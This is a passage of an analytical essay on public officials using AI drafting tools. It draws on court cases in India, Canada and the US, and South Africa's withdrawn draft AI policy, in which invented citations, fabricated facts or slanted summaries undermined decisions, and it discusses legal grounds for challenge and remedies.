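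The agency wanted the tool because weekly claims rose from about 20,000 to 200,000 during the pandemic, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The tool's backers told Route Fifty that it made the process four times quicker. NASCIO (2025), the association of state technology chiefs, published a favourable account that stresses the repetitive work and the number of documents in each appeal.

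The backlog has since subsided, and the time savings are now less obvious. According to the agency's figures in The Nevada Independent, the tool takes five minutes and a human review adds 10 to 30 minutes. Without the tool, an appeal takes from 10 minutes to several hours. The tool could therefore slow down the simplest appeals. It would save the most time on complicated ones, where the referee has the most to check.

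Google's contract requires the tool's rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers, in nine cases out of ten. At that accuracy, a referee who signed every draft would issue about 100 wrong rulings in every 1,000. During testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said staff had fixed both problems and people would review everything the tool did.

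In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (2025), the American law professor Frank Pasquale uses Nevada's plan to have Google's AI help decide unemployment benefit cases to argue that thinking is a duty officials may not delegate. He worries that referees will sign plausible rulings to keep up their measured productivity. He quotes Gizmodo's original report of the plan, *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, which says that a referee who agrees with the AI's recommendation signs it. A referee who disagrees has to revise it, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy. This is sensible quality control for the software, but it makes agreement the easier choice for the referee. A carelessly signed ruling may also be hard to overturn, because a Nevada court reviewing the case cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's.

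Pasquale rejects the comparison with a human clerk for two reasons. First, a clerk has some experience of the world to which they apply the law and can appreciate what losing a benefit would do to someone, while a model predicts tokens. Second, some laws require the decision-maker personally to consider what people have submitted, so the quality of the assistant is irrelevant.

His first ground is the weaker one. It may be a good reason to keep a model from deciding an appeal, but a referee who has listened to the claimant can supply the understanding and leave the wording to software. Nevada's referees conduct the hearings, so they start out knowing more about the case than an officer who sees only a file.

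For the second ground he relies on *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), in which an Australian minister had to consider representations about land that Aboriginal women regarded as sacred, and used a summary of them. Justice Kiefel of the Federal Court said that a minister who reads only a summary is considering "someone else's view". Justice Burchett said the minister could have help in finding out what the documents said, but not in judging their worth. This is the same demand for active thought that the minister failed to meet in *Carrascalao*. It counts directly against an officer who reads the machine's letter instead of the file, but not against one who reads the file and then uses the machine to write.

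Pasquale makes exceptions. He thinks a traffic camera's ticket needs no human reasoning, and that it is excessive to expect a minister to read every one of 700 pages. He also concedes that American courts ask mainly for an explanation, while Australian courts ask for consideration. An American claimant may therefore have no doctrine for challenging a good explanation that nobody thought through.

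In *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, Dooling, who teaches law at Ohio State University, argues that when American regulators must give reasons for a rule, writing those reasons is part of the duty. On this view, they may not outsource the writing, even if they edit the draft afterwards, because writing exposes weak reasoning and a busy editor tends to accept the draft's framing. In *Ultimate Vision*, the Federal Court of Australia raised the same concern, quoting an earlier ruling on the "inevitable constraints on thought" that come with adopting other people's conclusions and wording.

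Dooling does not expect cabinet secretaries to draft their own rules, because a rule is the work of the whole agency. She counts an AI system as an outsider, along with contractors and lobbyists. A model that follows the agency's own instructions is hardly as much of an outsider as a lobbyist, but if it drafts a rule, nobody in the agency may have worked through the problem. Her restriction makes most sense for regulations, which involve many contestable choices and affect many people. If it applied to every benefit letter, an officer with clear, recorded grounds for a decision could not get help with the grammar.

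### The case for drafting tools

Supporters of drafting tools compare their output with the stock paragraphs and jargon that overworked officials often send out now, even when the officials have sound grounds for their decisions. Pesch (2025), in *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, concludes that authorities can meet their duty to give reasons with machine-generated text in some circumstances. She emphasises oversight and software designed so that officials can actually exercise it. Hendrickx (2024), in *The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation?*, finds that generative drafting can both strengthen and weaken the legitimacy of judges' decisions.

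A more radical defence accepts that officials will sometimes sign without thinking. The law professor Adam Samaha, whom Pasquale quotes, argues that rubber-stamping can produce decisions of acceptable quality at tolerable cost when officials have too much to do. This may be true of the outcomes, but if a claimant correctly wins or loses because a reliable tool recommended it, the referee's stated reasons are still not the referee's own. Samaha's argument is really for letting the state automate the decision openly, under a law that says so.

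A drafting tool could be designed not to start until the officer has entered a finding on each disputed point and named the document that supports it. In Ms Tramp's case, the officer would have to enter the width of the pavement, the source of the measurement and an assessment of her survey. If the officer left the survey blank, the draft would contain a gap instead of a plausible sentence. The kiosk officer who thought the street was closed to traders would have to enter that belief as a finding and cite a source for it, and he would find none. Such a tool would restore some of the discipline of writing. It would also be slower than a chat window, and a department that bought it to save time might be tempted to make the entries optional.

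### If the official decided before the draft existed

Deciding before the reasons are drafted is often good practice, but it does not guarantee that the reasons are honest. Judges commonly reach a conclusion and write it up afterwards, and their reasons are not generally regarded as a sham. Honesty depends on whether the official had grounds for the decision when making it.

Hendrickx mentions an English Court of Appeal judge who used ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and write part of a judgment. The judge, Lord Justice Birss, explained in 2023 that he already knew the answer and had been about to write much the same paragraph himself. He could recognise a correct paragraph because he knew the content, and he took responsibility for it.

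When an officer has only a strong feeling that an application is doubtful, a model will supply the grounds she lacks, and she may come to believe that they describe what she had noticed. The applicant then has to argue against grounds that the officer adopted after making up her mind.

An officer who reads the draft before deciding may end up with more honest reasons than one who has already decided. If she reads the file and the draft with an open mind and is persuaded by the draft's point about the savings, that point is her real reason when she signs. The danger is that she considers only the questions the draft raises, checking the savings carefully but never asking about an argument it left out.

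In all of these situations, we can test a stated ground by asking whether the official would have decided differently if it had been false. Suppose the inspector misread the tape, and the pavement in Station Road is 4 metres wide. Ms Tramp's kiosk would then leave 2.2 metres and comply with the bylaw. If an officer would now grant the licence, the pavement was his reason for refusing it. The officer who thought the street was closed to traders would still refuse, so the pavement was not his reason. Chen and colleagues tested language models in much the same way, by adding a hint and checking whether the answer changed.

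A court cannot rerun an official's decision, and following *Ermakov*, English judges are cautious about reasons that an official recalls months later. Two or three lines entered in the file before the official opens the drafting tool would be much better evidence. A note such as "Savings £2,100, rules require £6,000, no other funds shown" takes less than a minute to write. If the letter then says that the applicant contradicted her employer, anyone who compares it with the note can see that the official did not find this.

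## Invented facts and cases in individual decisions

Much of the case law on invented material in official decisions comes from India, where tax and customs officers have cited judgments that do not exist. In October 2025 the Bombay High Court dealt with three such citations in *KMG Wires v National Faceless Assessment Centre*.

### KMG Wires and the three judgments

KMG Wires declared an income of ₹3.09 crore for the 2023–24 assessment year (a crore is ten million). The National Faceless Assessment Centre, through which India's tax department assesses taxpayers without meeting them, assessed it at ₹27.91 crore. Two additions made up the whole difference, according to the court order reproduced in Tax Heal's *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier's Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025).

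The smaller one, ₹2.16 crore, consisted of purchases from a metal supplier that the assessing officer refused to accept. On 4 March 2025 the department had asked the supplier for details and given it one day to answer. The supplier replied on 8 March, confirmed the sales and enclosed invoices, transport receipts and tax returns, about 100 pages in all. The officer's order of 27 March stated that the supplier had never replied.

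The other ₹22.66 crore came from loans that the company's directors had made to it. Indian tax law lets an officer treat money credited in a company's books as income if the company cannot explain it. The officer used the highest balance of the loans, including what the company already owed when the year began, and cited three judgments that do not exist. According to the company's lawyer, several real rulings, including some from the Bombay High Court itself, bar officers from counting the opening balance. The officer had not warned the company about this addition or shown it the calculation.

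The department apologised for overlooking the supplier's reply, called the citations an error and said it had since corrected them. But it defended the addition for purchases because its inspectors had found no such business at the supplier's address. It also argued that the company should pursue the ordinary tax appeal it had already filed. The judges instead quashed the assessment, the tax demand and a penalty notice, without ruling on how much the company had earned.

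They held that the department had breached natural justice, the traditional name for fair procedure, because the officer had ignored the supplier's reply and had made the larger addition without giving notice or showing workings. They discussed AI only in a remark that people now rely heavily on what AI systems produce, but that an official who decides cases must not do so "blindly" and must cross-check the results, or "mistakes like the present one creep in". They evidently suspected a chatbot, but they said it was for the officer to show where the judgments had come from, and they made no finding that AI had written anything.

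ThePrint's *HC quashes I-T assessment order, flags non-existent AI-generated case laws* (2025) quotes the court as calling the judgments "AI-generated", but the order does not use the phrase. The headnote in the legal digest *KMG Wires Pvt. Ltd. v. NFAC* (2025) more carefully separates the court's holding, that natural justice was breached, from its observation, which was the warning about AI. The company would probably have won even if all three judgments had been real.

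### Zero tolerance in India's Supreme Court

In *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), the Supreme Court of India looked up six judgments that a tribunal had cited when it allowed a bank's insolvency claim against a company to proceed. Three did not exist. The other three were real, one of them under a different name, but did not contain the paragraphs the tribunal had quoted. The bank swore that its lawyers had not supplied the citations, so they came from the tribunal's own research. An appeal tribunal had then listed all six in its own ruling without noticing anything wrong.

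The judges said that a decision relying on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether the invention affected it directly or indirectly. Courts must set such a decision aside even if only "an iota" of invented material went into it.

Two months later the same court applied this to an official's order in *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India* (2026). A customs officer in Surat had imposed a penalty of ₹425 crore for declaring natural diamonds as lab-grown to pay a lower tariff. The officer signed the order on 8 October 2025, two days after *KMG Wires*, and the Gujarat High Court upheld it. Justice Datta reported that some of the judgments cited in the order did not exist and that some real ones did not support the principles the officer had drawn from them. The government's lawyer did not contest this. The higher court set the penalty aside without considering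 whether the diamonds were natural or lab-grown.

In the Gujarat High Court's *Faiz Enterprise* case, a probationary state tax officer apologised for using AI to draft an order that cited non-existent and irrelevant judgments, as Thyagarajan reports in *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders*. The court quashed the order and the appeal proceedings that followed it, according to LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026). It also made the tax department's new instructions on AI binding, so officers who ignore them risk contempt of court.

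The warnings have not stopped the practice. On 11 August 2026, 40 days after the *Pooja Ramesh Singh* ruling, a customs commissioner issued an order against Quanta Logistics that cited two non-existent Supreme Court judgments. Joshi reports in *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments* that the company asked for copies, and that the department could not provide them and then agreed that the court should quash the order. Bar and Bench reports in *P&H High Court sets aside GST notice which contained AI suggestions* that the annexure to a GST notice still contained an AI tool's suggestions for improving the draft.

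In other countries, invented law has turned up mostly in court filings rather than official decisions. South Korea's court administration is considering fines because lawyers have cited "ghost precedents", according to The Star's *AI 'ghost cases' haunt South Korean courtrooms* (2026). Israeli police cited two nonexistent legal clauses to oppose the return of a man's phone, then withdrew the document when his lawyer pointed this out, according to Ynetnews' *Judge slams police for using fake ChatGPT legal citations in court case*. Québec's Superior Court has annulled an arbitrator's award because of AI hallucinations, though the arbitrator was not a state official. Practical Law's *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award* (2026) calls this the first Canadian ruling on a decision-maker's use of AI.

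### The refusal of Kémy Adé

A Canadian refusal letter contained invented facts about the applicant herself. Kémy Adé, a French scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, was a postdoctoral researcher at McMaster University when she applied for permanent residence. In February 2026 the immigration department refused her application, saying that her duties did not match the Canadian work experience she claimed. The letter described those duties as "wiring and assembling control circuits", building robot panels and programming. She had never done any of this work or claimed to.

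In March, the Toronto Star reported that Canada's immigration department had refused a woman's application for permanent residence based on job duties invented by AI. *Canada rejects Nigerian's permanent residence application* (Peoples Gazette, 2026) summarizes the report more fully than most, but gets her nationality wrong. A disclaimer at the bottom of the refusal letter said that generative AI had supported the processing of her application. According to the Star's account, quoted in haroldbasset's Slashdot post *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, the disclaimer also said that an officer had verified all the generated content and that AI had not been used to make or recommend the decision. The Star believed this was the first time the department had explicitly mentioned generative AI in a refusal.

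Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, said he could not understand how any human could have made the decision. The department replied that a human officer had made it and that generative AI had played no role in the decision-making. Vukelic asked the department to reconsider, and it reopened the file.

The disclaimer could be accurate in a narrow sense, since an officer may have read the generated text, found it coherent and then personally decided to refuse the application. But the refusal depended on Adé's job duties, so if the tool supplied them, it supplied the ground for the refusal. Nobody outside the department can be sure that it did, because a clerk who mixed up two applicants' files could have caused the same mistake. Either way, an officer who had compared the letter with her application would have seen that the letter described an electrical technician's job instead of hers.

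In November 2024 the department told Parliament that it used no external tools such as ChatGPT to support decisions on applications (openparliament.ca, 2024). New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that, since the Adé case, the department has said officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application. These statements are consistent with the letter only if the tool was internal and describing an applicant's work is not part of deciding her application, but the Adé case is good evidence that such descriptions are part of the decision.

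### Grounds of challenge

Someone who finds an invention in a decision has to connect it to a ground on which a court can act. Outside India, these are grounds that courts developed long before language models, and four of them cover most cases:

- An unfair hearing. People should know the case against them and have a chance to answer it. KMG Wires could not tell the officer that the three judgments were missing, because it did not know that the officer planned to tax the loans.
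- Failure to consider evidence. The supplier's 100 pages are an example, and so is whatever Adé had written about her research.
- Error of law. An officer who follows an invented judgment may apply a rule that does not exist. If KMG's lawyer was right about opening balances, the officer did exactly that. But an invented citation for a correct statement of law leaves the law as it was, and does not support this ground.
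- Irrationality, which includes findings that no evidence supports. Robodebt's averages failed on this ground in Australia. In the UK, a hallucination might open the door to the same argument, according to Jenner & Block's *Government Pressure on Regulators Could Prompt Premature AI Adoption*. In Canada, Powell (2026), in *When AI gets it wrong*, advises applicants that the Federal Court can set aside a refusal based on facts that are not in their file.

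English law has a further ground of challenge that suits invented facts well. In *E v Home Secretary* (2004), a case about two asylum seekers, the Court of Appeal held that a mistake of fact can make a decision unfair and therefore unlawful. The mistake must concern an existing fact that is uncontentious and objectively verifiable. The applicant must not have caused the mistake, and it must have played a material, but not necessarily decisive, part in the reasoning. In England, an applicant in Adé's position would meet all these conditions with a letter from her university.

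The choice of ground also affects how the department must remake the decision. If it loses for failing to give a hearing, it must hear the person first. If it loses on an error of law, it may be able to apply the right rule to the same file and refuse again within a week.

### Whether the invention made a difference

Most courts will not quash a decision over a mistake that changed nothing. A mistake is material if the decision might have been different without it, and countries differ on how likely that has to be. In England, a statute generally stops the High Court from granting a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the mistake. Australia's High Court asks whether the decision could realistically have been different, a test that is easier for an applicant to meet.

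In *Horvath*, decided on 3 November 2026, the Federal Court of Canada had to assess an invented quotation. Canada had accepted a Hungarian man as a refugee in 2016, and a tribunal removed that status in 2024 because Hungary had convicted him of harassing a former partner. The case depended on whether harassment was a "serious" crime under the Refugee Convention. The tribunal quoted a Federal Court ruling as saying that Canadian courts had "consistently held" that it was. No such ruling exists, as Mach (2026) reports in *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status*.

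The quotation came from a case that did not exist, and it answered the pivotal question. Justice Grant said it would not have mattered much if the tribunal had forgotten to give the reference for a real case, or had accurately paraphrased established law without citing any. Justice Grant also found other errors and sent the man's case back. Nobody had argued that the tribunal used AI. The man's own lawyer blames carelessness with a large amount of case law, and the tribunal says it tells its members not to use AI in their decisions. The judge did not need to know where the quotation came from, which is encouraging for applicants because they can rarely prove how an official wrote something.

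The same false statement can be material in one case and harmless in another. For example, a visa applicant's savings may be too small, and her refusal may also cite an invented contradiction between her bank statements and her employer's reference. If the officer has no power to make exceptions, the refusal stands on the savings alone. If the officer may accept a parent's promise of support instead, the invented contradiction could be why the officer did not believe the promise.

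Sometimes nobody can measure how much invented material affected a decision. In *KMG Wires*, the invented judgments supported only the inclusion of the opening balance, which might have accounted for nearly all of the ₹22.66 crore or very little of it. The company could not tell because the officer never showed it the calculation.

India's Supreme Court avoids these questions by refusing to ask whether an invented precedent affected the decision. This approach has some advantages. An officer asked about a fake case has every reason to say that it made no difference. An invented precedent also shows that nobody checked the draft, which casts doubt on the rest of it. And officers who know that a single fake case will invalidate an order have a strong incentive to look cases up.

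But the rule can harm people who did not cause the error. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, the bank had to start its claim again, nearly two years after the tribunal's first ruling, because of judgments it had never cited. Read literally, the rule would also leave a trader who wins a licence with "no decision" to rely on if the order contains one fake citation, much like Pintarich with his letter from the Australian tax office. The court presumably did not mean this, since it formally set aside the tribunals' orders, which would have been unnecessary if those orders had never existed.

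The rule also would not obviously cover invented facts like Adé's job duties, because the court said it was concerned with invented material presented as precedent. Such facts can do more harm than a superfluous citation. Grant's approach in *Horvath* is better because it can deal with both invented facts and invented precedent. Courts could strengthen it by presuming that an invention was material unless the department, which has the evidence, proves otherwise.

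### Errors that nobody can look up

An invented case is among the easiest errors to find in a machine-drafted decision. Quanta needed only to search the databases and ask for a copy. An invented paragraph in a real case takes longer to find because someone has to open the judgment, and a real case cited for the wrong principle takes longer still because someone has to read and understand it. People still miss such errors, as when the six citations in *Pooja Ramesh Singh* got past an appeal tribunal.

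No database contains Adé's job duties, but she knew at once that the stated duties were wrong. Applicants are less able to spot false statements about other people. KMG Wires was able to disprove the claim that its supplier had never replied, but only because it obtained the reply.

A slanted summary is much harder to find. Suppose that an applicant must show continuous paid work, and her employer writes:

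> Ms Osei has worked here full time since January 2023. She took four months' maternity leave in 2024, on full pay, and returned to a more senior post.

A tool summarises this for the officer:

> Employer confirms employment since January 2023, with a four-month absence in 2024.

Everything in the summary is true. The officer reads it, worries about the gap and refuses the application, stating that the applicant has not shown continuous paid employment. The applicant will probably think that the officer misread the employer's letter or did not believe it. If she goes to court, the judge will find the letter in the file. Canadian judges presume that an officer considered the whole file, although they are readier to doubt this when the officer's reasons leave out important evidence. The refusal does not disclose that the officer saw only the summary. The mistake-of-fact rule in *E* would not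 help her much either, because she could not show that any fact in the summary is false.

Bellissimo (2026), a Canadian immigration lawyer, argues that case summaries and refusal templates already go beyond assisting officers by structuring and filtering what they see. Yameena Ansari, another immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that the records available to applicants contain no simple note of whether automated sorting was used in their case.

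The problem is worse when the summary is the only account of what happened. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that a police report is often the only official record of an incident and can affect decisions from pretrial detention to plea bargains. Language models can now draft these reports from audio. A defence lawyer who suspects that a report makes a hesitant answer sound like an admission has nothing to compare it with unless the police kept the recording.

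Omissions may also be more common than inventions, as they were among Ontario's AI scribes. The court cases, however, involve many invented judgments and hardly any slanted summaries. Lawyers find the errors they can look up, so the cases are a poor guide to what drafting tools usually get wrong.

### When the same tool drafts the new decision

In all the Indian cases that reached a final decision, the winner got a fresh decision at best. In *KMG Wires*, the judges set unusually detailed conditions for the new decision. The officer had to send a new notice setting out each proposed addition, hold a personal hearing, give the company at least seven days to respond to any judgments the officer planned to use, and deal with all the company's arguments by 31 December 2025. In *Gadiya*, the Supreme Court sent the diamond case to a different officer of the same rank and left it to the appointing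 authority to consider action against the first one. Neither court told the department to stop using AI or to disclose whether it used AI again.

Having a new officer decide the case again is probably enough to correct invented citations. They occur more or less at random, so a second draft is unlikely to repeat them, and after one defeat in court somebody will check. A slant is more likely to recur. Suppose that a tool describes Ms Osei's paid leave as an "absence" in eight drafts out of ten. She could win in court and still face an 80% chance that the next officer receives the same misleading summary. The new officer's open mind does not help if both officers read that summary instead of her employer's letter. The file may also contain the quashed decision, and a model that receives the whole file may treat the old findings as established facts.

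The *KMG Wires* condition about judgments suggests a remedy. A court could require the department to send the applicant any machine-written summary of her evidence and give her seven days to correct it before an officer decides. Departments could do this without waiting for a court, though it would take up some of the time the tool saves. Adé could have explained in about a minute that she does not build robot panels. Ms Osei could add that her leave was paid, because she knows what her employer wrote and would notice the omission.

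## Invented evidence in policies and rules

Kémy Adé knew at once that she had never built a robot panel, but when a department invents a study to support a policy, few readers can spot the invention as easily. The policy may affect thousands of people, but it doesn't describe any of them, so only the researchers named on the study are likely to recognise it as false on sight. Anyone else has to look the study up, and may then find that no court will consider the matter.

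### Texts that bind nobody

Many ministry publications, including strategies, research reports and discussion drafts, have no legal effect. Courts mostly review acts that change somebody's legal position, so they usually decline to examine a strategy, even if its footnotes cite invented sources. The duty to give reasons is often limited too. Australia's section 13 covers decisions "of an administrative character", which excludes regulations and general policies, and the EU's Article 296 covers legal acts but not reports.

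Guidance to officials comes closer to having legal effect, but English courts allow wide discretion over what it says. In *R (A) v Home Secretary* (2021), the UK Supreme Court considered guidance to the police on telling the public about child sex offenders. It held that such guidance is unlawful if it authorises or approves unlawful conduct by the people who follow it. Citing an invented study of reoffending rates would not by itself make the guidance unlawful under that test, because the police could follow the guidance and still obey the law.

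Non-binding guidance can still do harm through the decisions that officials base on it. Suppose a manual for visa officers includes the claim that applicants sponsored by a cousin overstay three times as often as others, with a citation to a study that does not exist. The only instruction is to bear this in mind. Officers then refuse 4,000 such applicants, writing in each letter that they are not satisfied that the applicant will leave. Each applicant can challenge her own refusal, but the letter does not mention the study, and she may never see the manual.

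### Where the law reaches the evidence

Some statutes require agencies to base policy on evidence. Under the US Endangered Species Act, for example, agencies must use the best scientific data available when they decide which species to protect. An agency that cites an invented study under such a law has been careless and has also failed to meet a legal requirement.

People can also challenge a policy through the rules on consultation. An English public body that consults must provide enough information for people to respond intelligently, and the Court of Appeal applied this rule strictly in a 2008 case about drugs for Alzheimer's disease. NICE, which advises the health service on treatments, had given a drug company a read-only version of its economic model. The court held that this was unfair because the company could see the results but could not test the assumptions. A company given a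 reference to a non-existent study would be even worse off. American courts have taken a similar approach since *Portland Cement* (1973), in which the federal appeals court in Washington objected to pollution limits based on test data that the environmental agency had not disclosed in time for comment.

These duties have large gaps. American agencies do not have to invite comments on general statements of policy or on grants, and under Australian law a regulation remains valid even if nobody consulted on it.

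Courts can also review a binding rule directly. In *Auer* (2024), the Supreme Court of Canada held that judges should ask whether a regulation is a reasonable use of the power Parliament granted, not whether it is good policy. Regulations normally come without reasons, so judges can look for the reasoning in other documents, such as the government's published analysis of a regulation's impact. An invented study in one of those documents could affect the court's review. In the United States, *State Farm* requires a rational connection between the facts and an agency's choice. That requirement also applies to some agency policies that are not regulations, and plaintiffs relied on it when they found invented research in two federal funding notices.

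### Seven footnotes on body literacy

Congress has funded the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program since 2010 and gave it $101 million for 2026. About three quarters of the money must go to repeating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", and the rest to developing and testing new ones (Hennepin County, *Plaintiffs' Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction*, 2026).

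On 23 June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) invited grant applications under new conditions. Recipients had to teach abstinence, avoid content that "normalizes" teenage sex, and promote "body literacy", which HHS described as an understanding of how a healthy body works. Three days later it began cancelling existing grants. It cancelled 53, worth about $68 million, according to NOTUS's *Judge Blocks Trump's Abstinence-Only Overhaul of Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program*. Two counties, a Planned Parenthood organisation and a sex education group sued on 14 July.

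Their lawyers had already checked the footnotes. On 4 July, a legal assistant tried to find all seven articles that HHS cited across the two notices. Kate Talmor, one of the lawyers, said in a sworn declaration that the assistant searched for each title, then checked the journal issue that HHS had cited, then the authors' lists of publications.

Two articles appeared not to exist. HHS cited one, by Kelli Hall, as pages 1 to 8 of a 2012 issue of the *American Journal of Public Health*, but that issue contains nothing by Hall and its print articles start at page 388. The other was supposedly published in 2004 by the Life Issues Institute, an anti-abortion group, but the group's online library does not contain it.

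Three more citations had real authors and nearly correct titles but the wrong journals. Lisa Manhart had published an article on overlapping sexual relationships "Among Urban 18-39-Year-Olds". HHS ended the title with "Among Adolescents" and cited the article in a passage about adolescents' decisions. Language models make this sort of mistake, since "adolescents" is more likely than "18-39-year-olds" to appear in a document about teenage pregnancy. The change also made an irrelevant study look relevant. HHS cited another of the real articles, a review of how well fertility-awareness methods prevent pregnancy, for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to stay abstinent.

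The last two articles existed as cited. Judging by their titles, one defines health promotion and the other measures whether a school course improved girls' knowledge of pelvic health. Neither seems to be about reducing pregnancies.

Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay* (2026) answers HHS's arguments, which were mainly about whether the court could hear the case. HHS said that most of the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not applied for the new grants, that the notices were not final because it had not yet awarded any money, and that Congress had left such choices to its discretion. Most challenges to a policy meet objections like these. The plaintiffs replied that the notices already determined who could compete, and that Congress had set standards by which a court could judge them. They also said that HHS had offered no defence of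 the footnotes.

On 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper of the federal district court in Washington barred HHS from implementing the new policy until the case is over, in *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026). In the accompanying opinion, which HealthDay (2026) quotes, he found it remarkable that HHS had cited studies that appeared not to exist or not to support its claims, and he called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". Like the Bombay judges in *KMG Wires*, he pointed to AI without finding that anyone had used it. He did not need such a finding, because the articles were missing regardless of who or what had written the notices.

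### How much the footnotes mattered

The remark comes on page 46 of a 61-page opinion, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). The plaintiffs themselves discussed the citations in one paragraph of a 45-page memorandum, as part of one of several arguments that the policy was arbitrary.

The other grounds were broader. Cooper accepted that HHS could form its own view of how to prevent teenage pregnancy, or even whether to try, but not that it could impose conditions on grants that "Congress did not intend or that are unreasonable or unexplained". K-12 Dive quotes his view that teaching teenagers to avoid pregnancy without discussing unprotected sex would "defy social reality, common sense, and scientific evidence alike". He concluded that the policy was likely arbitrary and capricious, the American legal standard for a badly reasoned decision. Another judge had struck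 down similar conditions in 2025, and Cooper wrote that HHS had "repackaged" them, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026).

HHS had also undermined its own case by conceding, in the notice for proven programmes, a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide". Cooper observed that under the earlier rules HHS would have struggled to fund a body literacy programme from that share of the money. The policy would probably have failed even if every footnote had been accurate, because the statute requires a programme that someone has tested and found effective, and seven genuine articles about body literacy would not have met that requirement.

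The false citations still weakened HHS's defense. American judges often defer to an agency on a disputed scientific question, so HHS's best reply would have been that it had studied the research and disagreed with the plaintiffs' experts. But judges can hardly defer to the agency's reading of an article that does not exist.

Crosscheck argues that the fabrications appeared exactly where the law required evidence and none existed, which fits the text of the notices. But it overstates the ruling when it says the judge found that HHS had "built" the policy on non-existent citations. The abstinence and ideological conditions matched priorities the administration had already announced, so HHS more likely chose the policy first and someone then asked for references.

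The plaintiffs won only part of what they wanted. Cooper declined to suspend the cancellations or make HHS process their renewals under the old rules, because disputes over cancelled grants may belong in the Court of Federal Claims (Education Week, 2026), a separate court for money claims against the federal government. HHS could reissue the notices under the previous guidelines, but the plaintiffs did not get their grants back.

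Such an order is also temporary and depends on which side seems likely to win. On 2 September the plaintiffs asked the court to make HHS hold the programme's funds, presumably because unspent money can lapse when the American financial year ends on 30 September. Georgetown Law's list of major filings runs to 16 September and includes no appeal. By then, about half of the government's 60 days to appeal had passed.

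### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's communications department published false references in a draft national AI policy that no court was likely to review. The Cabinet approved the draft on 25 March 2026, and the department published it on 10 April for comment until 10 June. UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) quotes the department calling the draft a "work-in-progress" and a "point of departure". Nobody could lose a licence or a benefit under it, and a judge would probably have called any challenge premature.

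News24 found that several academic journals cited in South Africa's draft national AI policy were "completely fictitious", ITWeb reports. On 24 April Article One, a public benefit organisation, wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, about at least six sources that appeared to be invented, according to MyBroadband's *South Africa officially withdraws draft AI policy with fake AI sources*. The draft had 67 references, according to SA Accounting Academy's *Withdrawal of Draft National AI Policy* (2026), so about one in eleven appeared to be invented, and perhaps more.

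Malatsi announced the withdrawal before the end of the month, rather than correcting the six references and continuing the consultation. Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) reports that he thought the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had gone into the draft without proper checks. allAfrica's *South Africa* reproduces the statement in which he said that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the draft's credibility.

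The formal withdrawal took much longer. The minister signed the notice, *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (Malatsi, 2026), on 4 June, and the Government Gazette published it on 12 June, two days after the deadline for comments. The official invitation to comment therefore stood for about six weeks after he had disowned the document. He gave no reason in the notice, so someone who later consults only the Gazette will learn that the government withdrew the policy but not that its references were false.

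Still, Malatsi acted less than three weeks after publication, and nobody had to sue. The draft was open for comment and its reference list was public, so outsiders could check the sources and had a reason to do so. The subject also helped, because a government proposing to regulate AI can hardly ignore sources that an AI invented in the proposal itself. In a policy that drew less attention, such as one on fishing quotas, the six false sources might have remained for years. Although the draft had passed through Cabinet, nobody who handled it before publication seems to have looked up the references.

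### Reports with no legal effect

Research reports are usually even less protected against invented evidence than consultation drafts, because nobody has to read them critically by a deadline. In May 2025 a White House commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "MAHA" ("Make America Healthy Again") report on children's health. According to HealthDay, the Washington Post found at least 21 dead links among the first version's 522 footnotes, and several of the cited studies did not exist. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and published a corrected version.

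The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published a report in which 26 of the 492 footnotes were faulty. A report on Poland's national brand is another case from 2026.

False references are easy to miss in a long report. Of ENISA's 492 footnotes, 26 were faulty, and a careful reader who checked ten at random would have about a 58% chance of finding none of them. The HHS notices had only seven footnotes, so a legal assistant could check them all, and the lawsuit gave the plaintiffs a reason to pay for the work. Hardly anyone outside an agency has a reason to check 492 footnotes.

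In the United States, the Information Quality Act of 2000 lets people ask an agency to correct information it has published, including in reports. But in *Salt Institute v Leavitt* (2006), a federal appeals court held that the Act does not give anyone a legal right to accurate information. The agency therefore has the final say on complaints about its own reports.

Publicity is then the main sanction, and its effects may not last. About a year after the embarrassment over the MAHA report, Kennedy's department issued the funding notices in which five of seven citations were bad. If the department had introduced a check on references in response to the embarrassment, it did not stop these citations from being published.

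Parliaments and auditors could do better than the press at catching invented evidence, because they can demand a copy of every source that supports a department's main findings. This would take little work, since a department that expected the request would collect the copies while drafting. An official who has to attach an article soon finds out if it does not exist. The requirement would not catch a real study that the department had misread, such as Manhart's, but a reviewer would at least have the study to read.

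### Plans to draft rules and laws with AI

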